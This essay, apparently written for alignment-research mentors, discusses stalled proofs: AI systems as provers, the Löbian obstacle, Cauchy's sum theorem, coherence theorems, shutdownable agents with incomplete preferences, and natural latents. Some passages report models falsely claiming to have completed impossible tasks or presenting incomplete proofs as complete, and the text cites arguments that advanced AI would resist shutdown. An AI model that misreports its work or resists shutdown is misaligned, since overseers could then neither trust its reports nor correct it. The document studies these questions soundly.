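A commutative semigroup is a set with an operation like multiplication in which neither order nor grouping matters. An ideal is a non-empty subset that contains the product of any of its elements and any element of the semigroup. The theorem is that if a commutative semigroup has no ideal other than itself, it is a group, which means it has an identity (an element that behaves like 1) and every element has an inverse.

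Savic analysed two attempts in detail. In one, a topologist, Dr. G, wrote the theorem down, stopped after two minutes, and went for a walk. An hour later he took an element $g$ and multiplied it by everything in the semigroup $S$ to get $gS$. This is an ideal, so it must be all of $S$. He started to write that $g$ therefore has an inverse, paused for 32 seconds, and crossed everything out. An inverse makes sense only if there is an identity, and he noted that the theorem didn't assume one.

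In the table, this looks like a missing assumption. To test it, he could look for a semigroup without an identity. The positive integers under addition are one, but 2, 3, 4 and so on form a smaller ideal, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The missing statement in fact follows from what he had already written:

1. Since $gS$ is all of $S$, it contains $g$, so $ge = g$ for some $e$.
2. Any element $x$ is $gy$ for some $y$, so $ex = egy = gy = x$. So $e$ is an identity.
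3. $gS$ also contains $e$, so $g$ has an inverse.

Dr. G had the right idea but had tried to use it in the wrong order. He then asked why having no smaller ideals should force an identity to exist, and wondered whether he could build a counterexample. The graduate student, L, assumed there was no identity and looked for a contradiction. He kept that plan for most of his 41 minutes, making small corrections, and never questioned the theorem. Savic suggests that Dr. G had learned to doubt statements by adjusting his own theorems after failing to prove them. Mason (2015), in *On Being Stuck on a Mathematical Problem*, describes the more usual reaction, in which people are so eager to get unstuck that they pay no attention to how they got stuck.

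These studies apply only partly to research. They involve a handful of people and standard results in algebra, and Savic chose Dr. G's recording partly because he talked a lot while working. More importantly, the theorems had known proofs, so Dr. G's suspicion was mistaken. His habit would have been more valuable in alignment theory, where the statement may well be false. A mentor can reasonably conclude that getting stuck on a true claim is normal, even for mathematicians, and that a failed attempt often reflects a bad choice of strategy. But the studies can't show how often a stalled research claim is false. Weber could also give students the fact they needed and see whether the proof then worked, while a mentor in alignment theory may not know which fact is needed.

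### AI systems as second provers

If the mentor doesn't know either, they can ask an AI system to attempt the proof. By the reasoning above, the system's failure is informative only if it can usually prove true claims of the same kind.

The best evidence on how often AI systems fail to prove true claims comes from First Proof, in which eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research in February 2026. The lemmas had been proved, but the proofs were unpublished. Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) report in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* that AI systems solved seven. If a system fails on 30–50% of true claims, its failure raises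 the probability that a claim is false from 50% to between 67% and 77%. That is much more informative than a novice's failure. But ten lemmas are a small sample, the models have improved since, and none of the lemmas depended on a newly invented definition.

The failure rate is far higher on hard open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five systems on 68 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Each problem was hard enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other systems resolved none. Suppose a system can prove only 3% of the true claims of some kind, and a given claim of that kind is equally likely to be true or false. If the system fails to prove the claim, the probability that it is false rises only from 50% to 51%.

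How much a failure reveals also depends on what the mentor asks for. Suppose a system proves 30% of true claims and refutes 30% of false ones. If the mentor asks it to settle a claim either way and it finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the odds that the claim is true don't change, because the system fails equally often on true and false claims. If the mentor asks for a proof and a counterexample in separate runs, they at least learn which search failed, and can judge each failure against how often that kind of search succeeds.

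Searching for counterexamples may be the better use of these systems for now. In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof 2026), a guide for young mathematicians, Andrew Sutherland remarks that AI is often better at disproving conjectures than at proving them. A striking example came two months later, in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is roughly that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. His counterexample is an explicit map that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place. Liu reports that someone verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof checker.

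On the other hand, Jin and colleagues found more proofs than disproofs in mathematics papers that disclosed substantive use of AI. These papers presented 510 named open problems as fully resolved, 329 by proof and 181 by disproof. The labels come from the papers' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics for the count. We can't tell from these figures whether Sutherland is right, since we don't know how many of the attempted conjectures were true, and people seldom publish failed attempts. But the figures do show that a named conjecture can easily be false.

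AI systems sometimes solve a problem by finding an existing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which researchers used AI to screen 700 Erdős conjectures that a database listed as open, and human experts then evaluated the output. They classified 13 of the conjectures as addressed, and for eight of these the solution was already in the literature. A literature search takes little effort and can quickly reveal that the mentee was missing a known technique.

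The other problem is that AI systems often produce wrong proofs. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, lost count of how often a model's output described an incomplete proof as complete. Etingof warns that a model's argument may rest on a well-hidden and absurd assumption, such as that all odd numbers are prime. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, and by Liu's account OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen within days. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking agent, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints he lists as tested. He co-develops such tools and says his notes are biased, and the count doesn't distinguish fatal errors from small ones.

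Proving a false claim is an impossible task, and models can behave badly on impossible tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Proving differs from coding, and newer models have replaced GPT-5.5, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a model might offer a false proof. Suppose half of the claims given to a system are true, and it proves 80% of the true ones and offers convincing false proofs of 30% of the false ones. When it returns a proof, the claim has only a 73% chance of being true. When it fails, the claim has a 78% chance of being false, compared with 83% if the system never gave false proofs.

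Checking the proofs with another model helps, but not as much as one might hope. Armstrong and colleagues found that models could spot bugs in proofs of problems they couldn't solve themselves, and they considered strict audits by a different model crucial. But in one of Liu's cases, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra went over a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding an error, and OSVerify then found one. Etingof also recommends audits by a different model, but warns that agreement between two or three models isn't strong evidence, since they can share training data and styles of error. The eight fellows from the same courses present the same difficulty.

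Writing the proof in Lean avoids most of this, but the mentee still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended, which isn't always easy, even for experts. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and Liu notes that people disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. If nobody else has used the mentee's definition of "goal", the mentee may be the only person able to make this check.

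An AI system's failed attempt is most useful when it includes an argument that someone can read. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Marc Lackenby used a system of AI agents on an open question in group theory. One agent wrote a proof, and a reviewer agent found a flaw and marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy" in the rejected proof, and when he read the criticism, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof.

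A failure can also reflect how people ran the system. Liu reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on its own gave only an incomplete answer to a question about matroids, which are structures from combinatorics. Rethlas, a program that runs GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop of writing and checking proofs, found a counterexample in five hours. So before drawing a conclusion from one failure, a mentor could ask the same system to prove a few statements known to be true in the same formalism. If it can't prove those either, its failure on the mentee's claim is very weak evidence against the claim.

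Even a perfect prover couldn't tell the mentee whether the concept is wrong. Proving a result is what Bowkis and colleagues call a crisp task, while judging a definition of agency is a fuzzy one, where experts may reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. (Etingof also advises beginners to try a problem before asking AI to solve it, since they need the practice.)

### When no attempt can succeed

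In all of these cases, a more skilled theorist or a newer model might still succeed where the first attempt failed. Occasionally theorists can rule that out. The best-known example in alignment theory is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

They considered agents that act only when they can prove that the action meets some condition, such as being safe. One possible action is to build a successor. The agent can't predict everything that its successor will do, so it needs a general reason to trust it. The natural argument is:

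1. The successor takes an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. The successor uses the same proof system as the agent.
3. Whatever this system can prove is true.
4. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent gets stuck at line 3. Here $\Box P$ means "this system can prove $P$". Line 3 requires the agent to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every statement $P$, inside the same system. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves $\Box P \to P$ for some statement $P$ can also prove $P$. A system that could prove line 3 could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove it.

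The proof is short. It needs a sentence $S$ that refers to its own provability, so that $S$ is equivalent to $\Box S \to P$. It also uses three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the rule of necessitation (if the system proves $A$, it proves $\Box A$), axiom K (from $\Box(A\to B)$ and $\Box A$, it can derive $\Box B$) and axiom 4 (from $\Box A$, it can derive $\Box\Box A$). Suppose that the system proves $\Box P \to P$. Then it can also prove each of these lines:

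1. $S \to (\Box S \to P)$, by the choice of $S$.
2. $\Box S \to (\Box\Box S \to \Box P)$, by necessitation and axiom K.
3. $\Box S \to \Box P$, because axiom 4 supplies $\Box\Box S$.
4. $\Box S \to P$, because we supposed that it proves $\Box P \to P$.
5. $S$, because line 4 is equivalent to $S$.
6. $\Box S$, by necessitation.
7. $P$, from lines 4 and 6.

A mentee who had never heard of Löb's theorem could spend months on line 3 of the agent's argument, believing they lacked a technique, even though no technique within the system could help. The cases they tried would all work, because whenever the system has already proved $P$, it can easily prove $\Box P \to P$. If the system proves only true statements, every instance of line 3 is also true, so they wouldn't find a counterexample either.

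The agent could instead build a successor with a weaker proof system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as showing that an agent can prove its successor's system consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. For instance, if $T_0$ is a basic system and each later system $T_{n+1}$ is $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true, then an agent using $T_{10}$ can justify a successor that uses $T_9$, and so on down to $T_0$. After ten generations, the agent using $T_0$ can't justify another successor this way, although people might have hoped that each generation would be more capable than the last.

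*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine rewriting its own code faces the same difficulty as one building a successor. It would want to be sure that everything it proves after the change is true, but it can't establish that even for the reasoning it uses now.

An impossibility proof rules out only the approaches it covers. Löb's theorem excludes only one kind of justification for trusting an AI system's successor, in which the agent proves the general soundness of its own proof system from within. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper itself contains two constructions that partly avoid this obstacle. Each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can provably justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

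It is also unclear whether any of this applies to real AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that recent successes have come from systems based on statistical learning, not logic. Current language models act without first finding a proof. The obstacle is probably most useful as a warning about a tempting argument, which makes it a case of what Wyeth calls scrying.

Because the theorem's premises are explicit, people can also try changing them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a standard logic of knowledge or belief that becomes inconsistent once the agent can form self-referring sentences like $S$. It proposes two logics that avoid this obstacle and are meant to keep a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. Anyone who changes the premises this way has to drop or weaken part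 of the standard account, then argue that the rest is still good enough for a rational agent.

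## Choosing whether to change the claim, the assumptions or the concept

Once a mentee has found the failing step, they can abandon the claim, narrow it, add the missing assumption or redefine one of its concepts. The best choice depends mostly on what they wanted to use the claim for.

The toy claim is that a machine which opens any requested door must know what every button does. It is simple enough to try all four options on. The claim fails when some door has no button, or when there are more buttons than doors.

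Abandoning the claim would make sense if the counterexamples had removed the reason for believing it, but that seems hasty here because the machine faced only two very simple requests. The mentee could instead narrow the claim to the one world they have checked, with two buttons that open different doors. They would then have something true to write up at the end of a fellowship, but the narrower claim wouldn't explain which feature of that world matters.

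Adding assumptions is more informative. The proof works if every door has a button and there are no more buttons than doors, but together these conditions mean that each door has exactly one button. Most real agents have several ways to get the same result, so the repaired theorem excludes nearly every case that prompted the question.

The mentee could instead redefine knowledge. Under the new definition, the machine would know its world if, for every door that some button opens, its choices showed which button to press. Both counterexamples would disappear and the proof would shrink to one line, because the new definition is the same as the proof's assumption about the machine's success.

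Currie writes repaired claims in a form that makes these faults easier to see. A conjecture has the form $\forall x(Px \to Qx)$, meaning that everything of one kind has some property. The repaired theorem is $\forall x(P'x \to Qx)$, where $P'$ combines the premises of the proof. If $P'$ implicitly contains $Q$, the theorem is empty. If hardly anything the mentee cares about satisfies $P'$, the theorem is true but nearly useless. It takes longer to find out whether $P'$ is useful outside this one proof. In *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), an appendix to the reissue of his book, Lakatos tests this by checking whether the concept also occurs in the proofs of other theorems. If it does, it may be of basic importance.

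In the button example, a better repair might be to change the requests. Suppose people can also ask the machine to open the left door with button C, or to signal that it can't. If the machine always gets such requests right, we can learn from its responses what every button does, however many there are. But this comes close to asking the machine to describe its world, which puts the conclusion back into the assumptions. The hard part is finding requests that people would plausibly make and that still reveal the machine's world. Dovetail offered its fellows roughly this project.

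### A sum that jumps

A good definition can make a proof short, so a short proof isn't always a sign of cheating. The standard example is uniform convergence, the condition missing from Cauchy's theorem about limits of continuous functions.

In his 1821 textbook, Cauchy stated the theorem for infinite series. If a series of continuous functions converges near some point, he claimed, its sum is continuous there too. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, discuss a series that seems to refute this:

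$$\sin x + \frac{\sin 2x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \dots$$

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum jumps at $x = 0$. The sum is 0 there because every term is 0. For $x$ between 0 and $2\pi$ the sum is $(\pi - x)/2$, which is about 1.57 just to the right of 0. Just to the left of 0 it is about −1.57.

Joseph Fourier already knew of such series, according to the page *Cauchy sum theorem* on the mathematics wiki nLab. In 1826 Niels Abel pointed out that the theorem "suffers exceptions". Cauchy then said nothing about it for several decades, according to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021).

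Let $s_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ terms and $r_n$ the remainder, so that $s = s_n + r_n$. In modern notation, the proof has to show that the sum $s$ changes very little when $x$ moves by a small amount $h$:

1. The function $s_n$ is a sum of finitely many continuous functions, so it changes very little if $h$ is small.
2. The series converges at $x$ and at $x + h$, so $r_n$ is small at both points if $n$ is large.
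3. So $s$ changes very little.

All three lines sound right. The gap appears when we put them together as an inequality:

$$|s(x+h) - s(x)| \le |s_n(x+h) - s_n(x)| + |r_n(x+h)| + |r_n(x)|.$$

Suppose we want the left side to be under 0.3, so we try to keep each term on the right under 0.1. We choose $n$ large enough for $r_n(x)$, and line 1 then gives a range of values for $h$. But $r_n(x+h)$ must also be under 0.1 for every $h$ in that range, and some of those points may need a larger $n$. Increasing $n$ changes $s_n$, which may need a smaller range for $h$, so we have to start again. The proof needs one $n$ that works at all the nearby points, but convergence only guarantees an $n$ for each point.

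The series of sines has no such $n$ near 0. For the remainder to fall below 0.1 and stay there takes roughly 100 terms at $x = 0.1$, 1,000 at $x = 0.01$ and 10,000 at $x = 0.001$. When Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853, he looked at the remainder after $n$ terms at the point $x = 1/n$. For large $n$ it is close to

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{\sin t}{t}\,dt \approx 0.62,$$

so taking more terms never removes the problem. It only moves it closer to 0.

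### From an exception to a concept

Lakatos describes exception-barring as the standard response to such cases before Seidel. Abel, for instance, restricted the theorem to power series (sums of powers of $x$), where it was safe.

In his 1847 note on a property of series that represent discontinuous functions, Seidel went back through Cauchy's proof to find its hidden assumption. He concluded that a series of continuous functions must converge arbitrarily slowly near a jump in its sum. This gives the theorem that if such a series doesn't converge arbitrarily slowly near a point, its sum can't jump there.

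The condition that rules out this slowness is uniform convergence. Ordinary convergence on an interval requires

$$\forall x\ \forall \varepsilon > 0\ \exists N\ \forall n \ge N:\ |r_n(x)| < \varepsilon,$$

and uniform convergence requires

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\ \exists N\ \forall x\ \forall n \ge N:\ |r_n(x)| < \varepsilon.$$

In the second, we have to choose $N$ before we know $x$. This is the single bound that line 2 of the proof needed, so the concept is proof-generated in Lakatos's sense.

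It is also a good repair. The condition is about remainders and doesn't assume that the sum is continuous, so it doesn't restate the conclusion. It still covers the series of sines on the interval from 0.1 to 6, where the series converges uniformly and its sum is continuous.

Uniform convergence is useful in other proofs too. Suppose we want the area under a sum to equal the limit of the areas under its partial sums $s_n$. Let $s_n$ be a triangular spike of height $2n$ on the interval from 0 to $1/n$. Its area is always 1, but at any fixed point $s_n$ is eventually 0, so the limit has area 0. Uniform convergence on a bounded interval rules out this mismatch. Lakatos reports that it was a hidden lemma in other proofs besides Cauchy's.

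Uniform convergence is a stronger condition than the claim needs, though. The functions $nx/(1 + n^2x^2)$ converge at every point to 0, which is continuous, but each equals ½ at $x = 1/n$, so the convergence isn't uniform. A condition taken from a proof covers the cases where that proof works, and the claim may be true in other cases too.

Another repair is also possible. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports a result by the logician Abraham Robinson that the theorem is correct if the series converges uniformly or if its partial sums are equicontinuous. Equicontinuity means that one range of $h$ works for every $s_n$. We can then choose the range first and pick $n$ afterwards, separately for each $h$, so ordinary convergence is enough. The series of sines fails this condition as well, because the slope of $s_n$ at 0 is $n$, which grows without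 limit. On a closed, bounded interval, a convergent series meets one condition exactly when it meets the other. On the entire real line the conditions differ, since the functions $x/n$ are equicontinuous and converge to 0, but not uniformly.

A failed step in a proof can usually be repaired in more than one way, even though a mentee may feel that only one definition will work. It helps to look for a second repair before getting attached to the first.

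### Doubts about the history

Historians dispute most of this neat story, in which an exception to a false theorem led to a new concept. They still argue about whether Cauchy's 1821 theorem was false. In the 1853 version he required the remainders to become infinitely small "always" (*toujours*), and he took this to cover points such as $x = 1/n$ with $n$ infinitely large. If he already meant this in 1821, the series of sines never met his hypothesis and was not a counterexample. Against this, *Cauchy's continuum* (2011) cites his remark that it is easy to see how to modify the statement so that no exceptions remain, which sounds as if he was correcting a mistake. Bascelli and colleagues say their own reading is compatible with either view.

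Cauchy justified adding "always" with a calculation that a critic could check, which showed a remainder that stays near 0.62 where his hypothesis requires one that vanishes. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) says that the stronger condition "bars Abel's counterexample". The addition could therefore look like monster-barring, but Cauchy didn't simply announce that the series was the wrong sort.

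A second doubt concerns Karl Weierstrass, whom many consider the real inventor of today's concept of uniform convergence. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, finds no place where Weierstrass explicitly mentions Cauchy's theorem or Seidel's work. A paper by Weierstrass dated 1841 uses the concept, but he published it only in 1894, and its notation appears in his lectures only long after 1841, so Viertel suspects the paper was heavily revised. The first trace Viertel can verify is in lecture notes from 1861. Weierstrass wanted to differentiate infinite series term by term, and first asked when such a series represents a continuous function.

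Mathematicians seem to have reached the concept by two routes, and only one fits Lakatos's account. In the other, Weierstrass introduced it while working out what a proof required, and we have no record that a particular counterexample led him to it. This second route is more encouraging than Lakatos's version for mentees whose proofs have stalled.

### The missing coherence theorem

Alignment theorists have a similar dispute about a theorem that may not exist. An agent maximises expected utility if each outcome can be given a number so that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety have cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that can't be described this way is liable to choose a course of action that is worse than another by its own preferences. These writers argue that advanced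 AI won't make such mistakes, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore probably seek resources and resist shutdown.

In Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, the argument is that none of the theorems people cite states this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

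- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse a preference.
- Continuity: no option is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed.

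Losses don't appear in the theorem. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about choosing worse policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose an agent has no preference between A, a Fabergé egg, and B, a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make the agent prefer that one. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Let A-minus be the egg with a dollar taken away. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

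Suppose the agent owns the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent knows both offers in advance. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it accepts both, it has paid a dollar for nothing. Someone might try to prove that a coherent agent can't end up here:

1. The agent swaps A for B, so it ranks B at least as high as A.
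2. It swaps B for A-minus, so it ranks A-minus at least as high as B.
3. So it ranks A-minus at least as high as A, which contradicts its preference for A.

The first two lines need completeness, because "the agent doesn't prefer A to B" implies "it ranks B at least as high as A" only if the agent ranks every pair of options. If its preferences are complete and transitive and it ranks A and B equally, A-minus is worse than B, and the agent refuses the second swap. If its preferences have a gap instead, there is no contradiction, and the result depends on how the agent chooses between options it can't rank. If it tosses a coin at each swap, it keeps the egg half the time, ends with the album a quarter of the time, and loses the dollar a quarter of the time.

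That loss also depends on a myopic choice rule, under which the agent considers only the two options currently on offer. Thornley proposes instead that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent then refuses A-minus and keeps the album.

Following this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its offers and its own later choices. Suppose it turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them isn't worse than A. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if B were worse than A, so that the agent had to take C, and C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent wouldn't have turned A down. An agent without foresight might give up the egg and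 then unexpectedly have to choose between the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two dollars, both of which the rule forbids.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written during a 2023 MATS fellowship, turns this idea into theorems. Petersen separates forcing money pumps, where the agent's preferences compel it to lose, from non-forcing ones, where they permit it to. Even a myopic agent is safe from forcing pumps under certainty, as long as its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. For non-forcing pumps, Petersen's rule has the agent compare whole plans and avoid any plan that was worse than another at an earlier point. An earlier candidate rule compared options only locally, so it failed when the agent reasoned backwards from its last choice. The repaired rule protects the agent in that case and under uncertainty.

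### The case for completeness

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. He objects to Thornley's kind of rule because the egg is already gone by the second swap. He argues that having once owned it is a sunk cost, and that the agent should care only about the options that remain, a principle he calls decision-tree separability.

An agent that accepts this can still protect itself by refusing the first swap, because going ahead might leave it with A-minus and can't leave it with anything it prefers to A. Gustafsson then designs a sequence of offers that exploits this caution. The agent starts with the egg and can stop at any point:

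1. Take the egg minus $1, or go on.
2. Take the egg minus $2, or go on.
3. Take the album, or go on.
4. Take the album minus $1, or keep the egg.

Suppose these small sums never settle the comparison between the egg and the album. At the fourth offer, either choice is permissible. At the third, going on could leave the agent with the album minus $1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it takes the album. At the second, it is effectively choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and could pick either. At the first, going on could leave it with the egg minus $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. The pump is therefore forcing, because the agent has to take the egg minus $1 although it could have kept the egg for free.

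Thornley's rule defeats it. By the fourth offer the agent has turned down the album, so it refuses the album minus $1 and keeps the egg. For the same reason, it refuses the egg minus $2 at the second offer. So if the agent goes on at the start, it can end up only with the egg or the album, and it keeps its dollar.

So the disagreement is about separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the common-sense objection that someone who sees a money pump coming will refuse the trade, even if that means making a choice they locally disprefer. Gustafsson replied to Thornley in a comment that his argument isn't about bad memory, since an agent may remember the egg and still have no reason to count it against A-minus at the second swap. This is a serious point about rationality, but its relevance to AI is less clear, because Thornley's target is the prediction that advanced systems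 will have complete preferences. A developer could presumably train such a system to follow the rule whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* makes a different criticism. Wentworth had earlier written that an agent with incomplete preferences isn't necessarily making a mistake. He withdrew this claim after another theorist, Nate Soares, persuaded him that such an agent can do better by making its preferences more complete.

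Their example is two people sharing a pizza, each of whom can veto a change of topping. David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, where higher is better, while John rates anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. Suppose that half the time they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to trade it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second.

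| Trades they accept | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2 |
| Mushroom to anchovy only | 3 | 1 |
| Anchovy to pepperoni only | 1.5 | 2.5 |

John and David would each gain by agreeing beforehand to drop their vetoes. But if offers of pepperoni are three times as common, this agreement leaves David 0.25 worse off on average, so Wentworth and Lorell add a lottery. If John always drops his veto and David drops his with probability one third, both gain 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a system with gaps like these always has an incentive to complete its preferences in some such way.

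They say the argument isn't fully rigorous and hope somebody else will make it so. They acknowledge that it assumes both people expect the same offers, and that their traders are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. The authors suggest that a designer or a training process could supply the foresight.

Petersen says Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is false, but the two results concern different agents. Wentworth and Lorell's system accepts a trade only if it prefers the new topping. If a planner like Petersen's had David and John's preferences, it would compare the rows of the table, see that "both" beats "neither" for each of them, and rule out "neither". It could then follow any of the other three. It would avoid the waste without deciding in advance how anchovy compares with pepperoni.

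### Which repairs bar monsters

The agent with the egg and the album is a counterexample to the claim that only expected-utility maximisers avoid such losses. Someone would be monster-barring if they replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences isn't really rational and gave no further reason.

Adding completeness to the theorem's assumptions is a poor repair for this purpose, although it looks like lemma-incorporation because the three-line proof needs it. Completeness is one of the four axioms that together amount to the conclusion, so the theorem would assume part of what people wanted it to establish. It would also exclude AI systems with preferential gaps, an important case because Thornley has proposed building such systems so that they will let people shut them down.

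Gustafsson improves on this by naming separability as a premise and deriving completeness from it and several others, so a critic knows what to attack. Separability is also a premise of his money pumps for transitivity, which by Lakatos's test makes it more promising for a mentee to study than completeness itself. But anyone who wants a conclusion about AI still has to argue that AI systems will satisfy separability.

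Thornley's rule also has a weakness. It forbids the agent from choosing anything worse than what it has turned down, so unsurprisingly the agent never ends up with anything worse. The more valuable result is the proof that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences, but that proof assumes foresight. A mentee who wanted to test the repair would start with that assumption.

Commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* made the opposite complaint about the post itself. One called the title straightforwardly wrong and thought Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion. The complaint about the title has some merit, since whether any coherence theorems exist depends on what the term covers, but it doesn't affect the example of the egg and the album.

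The clearest accusation of monster-barring concerns "trammelling", the worry that an agent following Petersen's rule will gradually start behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that is harmless because it chose its direction arbitrarily and could have chosen the other. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this redefines trammelling and ignores what people usually mean by it. The commenter thought that, in the usual sense, all the trammelling happens at the first moment.

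This is hard to settle because, as the pizza table shows, once the planner adopts "both", it chooses just like an agent that ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Petersen counts what the agent could have chosen at the start, while the commenter counts what it does afterwards. A developer who wants an AI to accept shutdown has to care about the latter, so the commenter's sense is probably the one to test. Petersen does have formal results for agents that can't foresee their choices. If no new options appear, their preferences don't become more complete at all, and if new options do appear, there is a permanent limit on how much more complete their preferences can become.

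Wentworth and Lorell replaced the claim that agents with gaps in their preferences lose something they had with the claim that these agents miss a gain they could have contracted for. The new claim is closer to a new conjecture than a repair, so it needs its own search for counterexamples. Wentworth says which of his earlier statements he is giving up, so the change isn't a dodge.

### When to stop

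A mentee can keep repairing a claim for as long as they can think of counterexamples, and each repair feels like progress. Lakatos writes of the diminishing returns of refutations. One reason to abandon the claim is that the last few repairs have all restated the conclusion or excluded the cases that mattered. Another is that nobody can name a belief about AI that the next repair would change.

The coherence dispute at least partly passes that second check, because it affects whether people could build a capable AI that allows shutdown. Extending the theorems to uncertain choices is clearly worthwhile, since any real agent faces uncertainty. Some other branches of the dispute are harder to justify. For example, Petersen also extends the theorems to puzzles in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. This could matter, but it is also the kind of problem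 that people pursue because it is interesting.

In *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, Wyeth thinks his own field is especially prone to this, and gives the example of a proposal to "take a quick detour to learn category theory". Someone who took up a conjecture to develop a better concept of preference can stop once they have the concept, even if the conjecture is still open.

It is better to keep a surrendered claim and its proof, with a note of the counterexample and of what would make the problem worth reopening, than to forget both, as Gamma did in Lakatos's classroom. After Soares persuaded Wentworth that incomplete preferences put an agent at a disadvantage, neither of them developed the argument for more than a year because it didn't seem a priority. Wentworth returned to it when Thornley entered a contest with a shutdown proposal that depended on the argument being wrong.

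## A refuted theorem about natural latents, 2025–2026

Wentworth and Lorell have also had a proof refuted in public. In August 2025 they published a theorem with a three-step proof, and about two months later Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the theorem was false. The comments under the posts record much of what both pairs tried next, including attempts that failed.

The theorem concerns latents, variables that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) hopes to understand abstraction well enough to look through an AI's internal concepts and choose one of them as a good target for the AI. This would work best if the AI had concepts that match ours. Whether it would was the open question about the diamond and the cameras. One commenter doubts it, because concepts like love and humour may depend on having a human mind.

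### When two agents must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. Both latents have to satisfy the first of these conditions, and Alice gets her guarantee exactly when hers also satisfies the second:

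- Mediation: once we know the latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas comes close to being one. We can estimate it accurately from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in a distant chunk by looking at those in this one.

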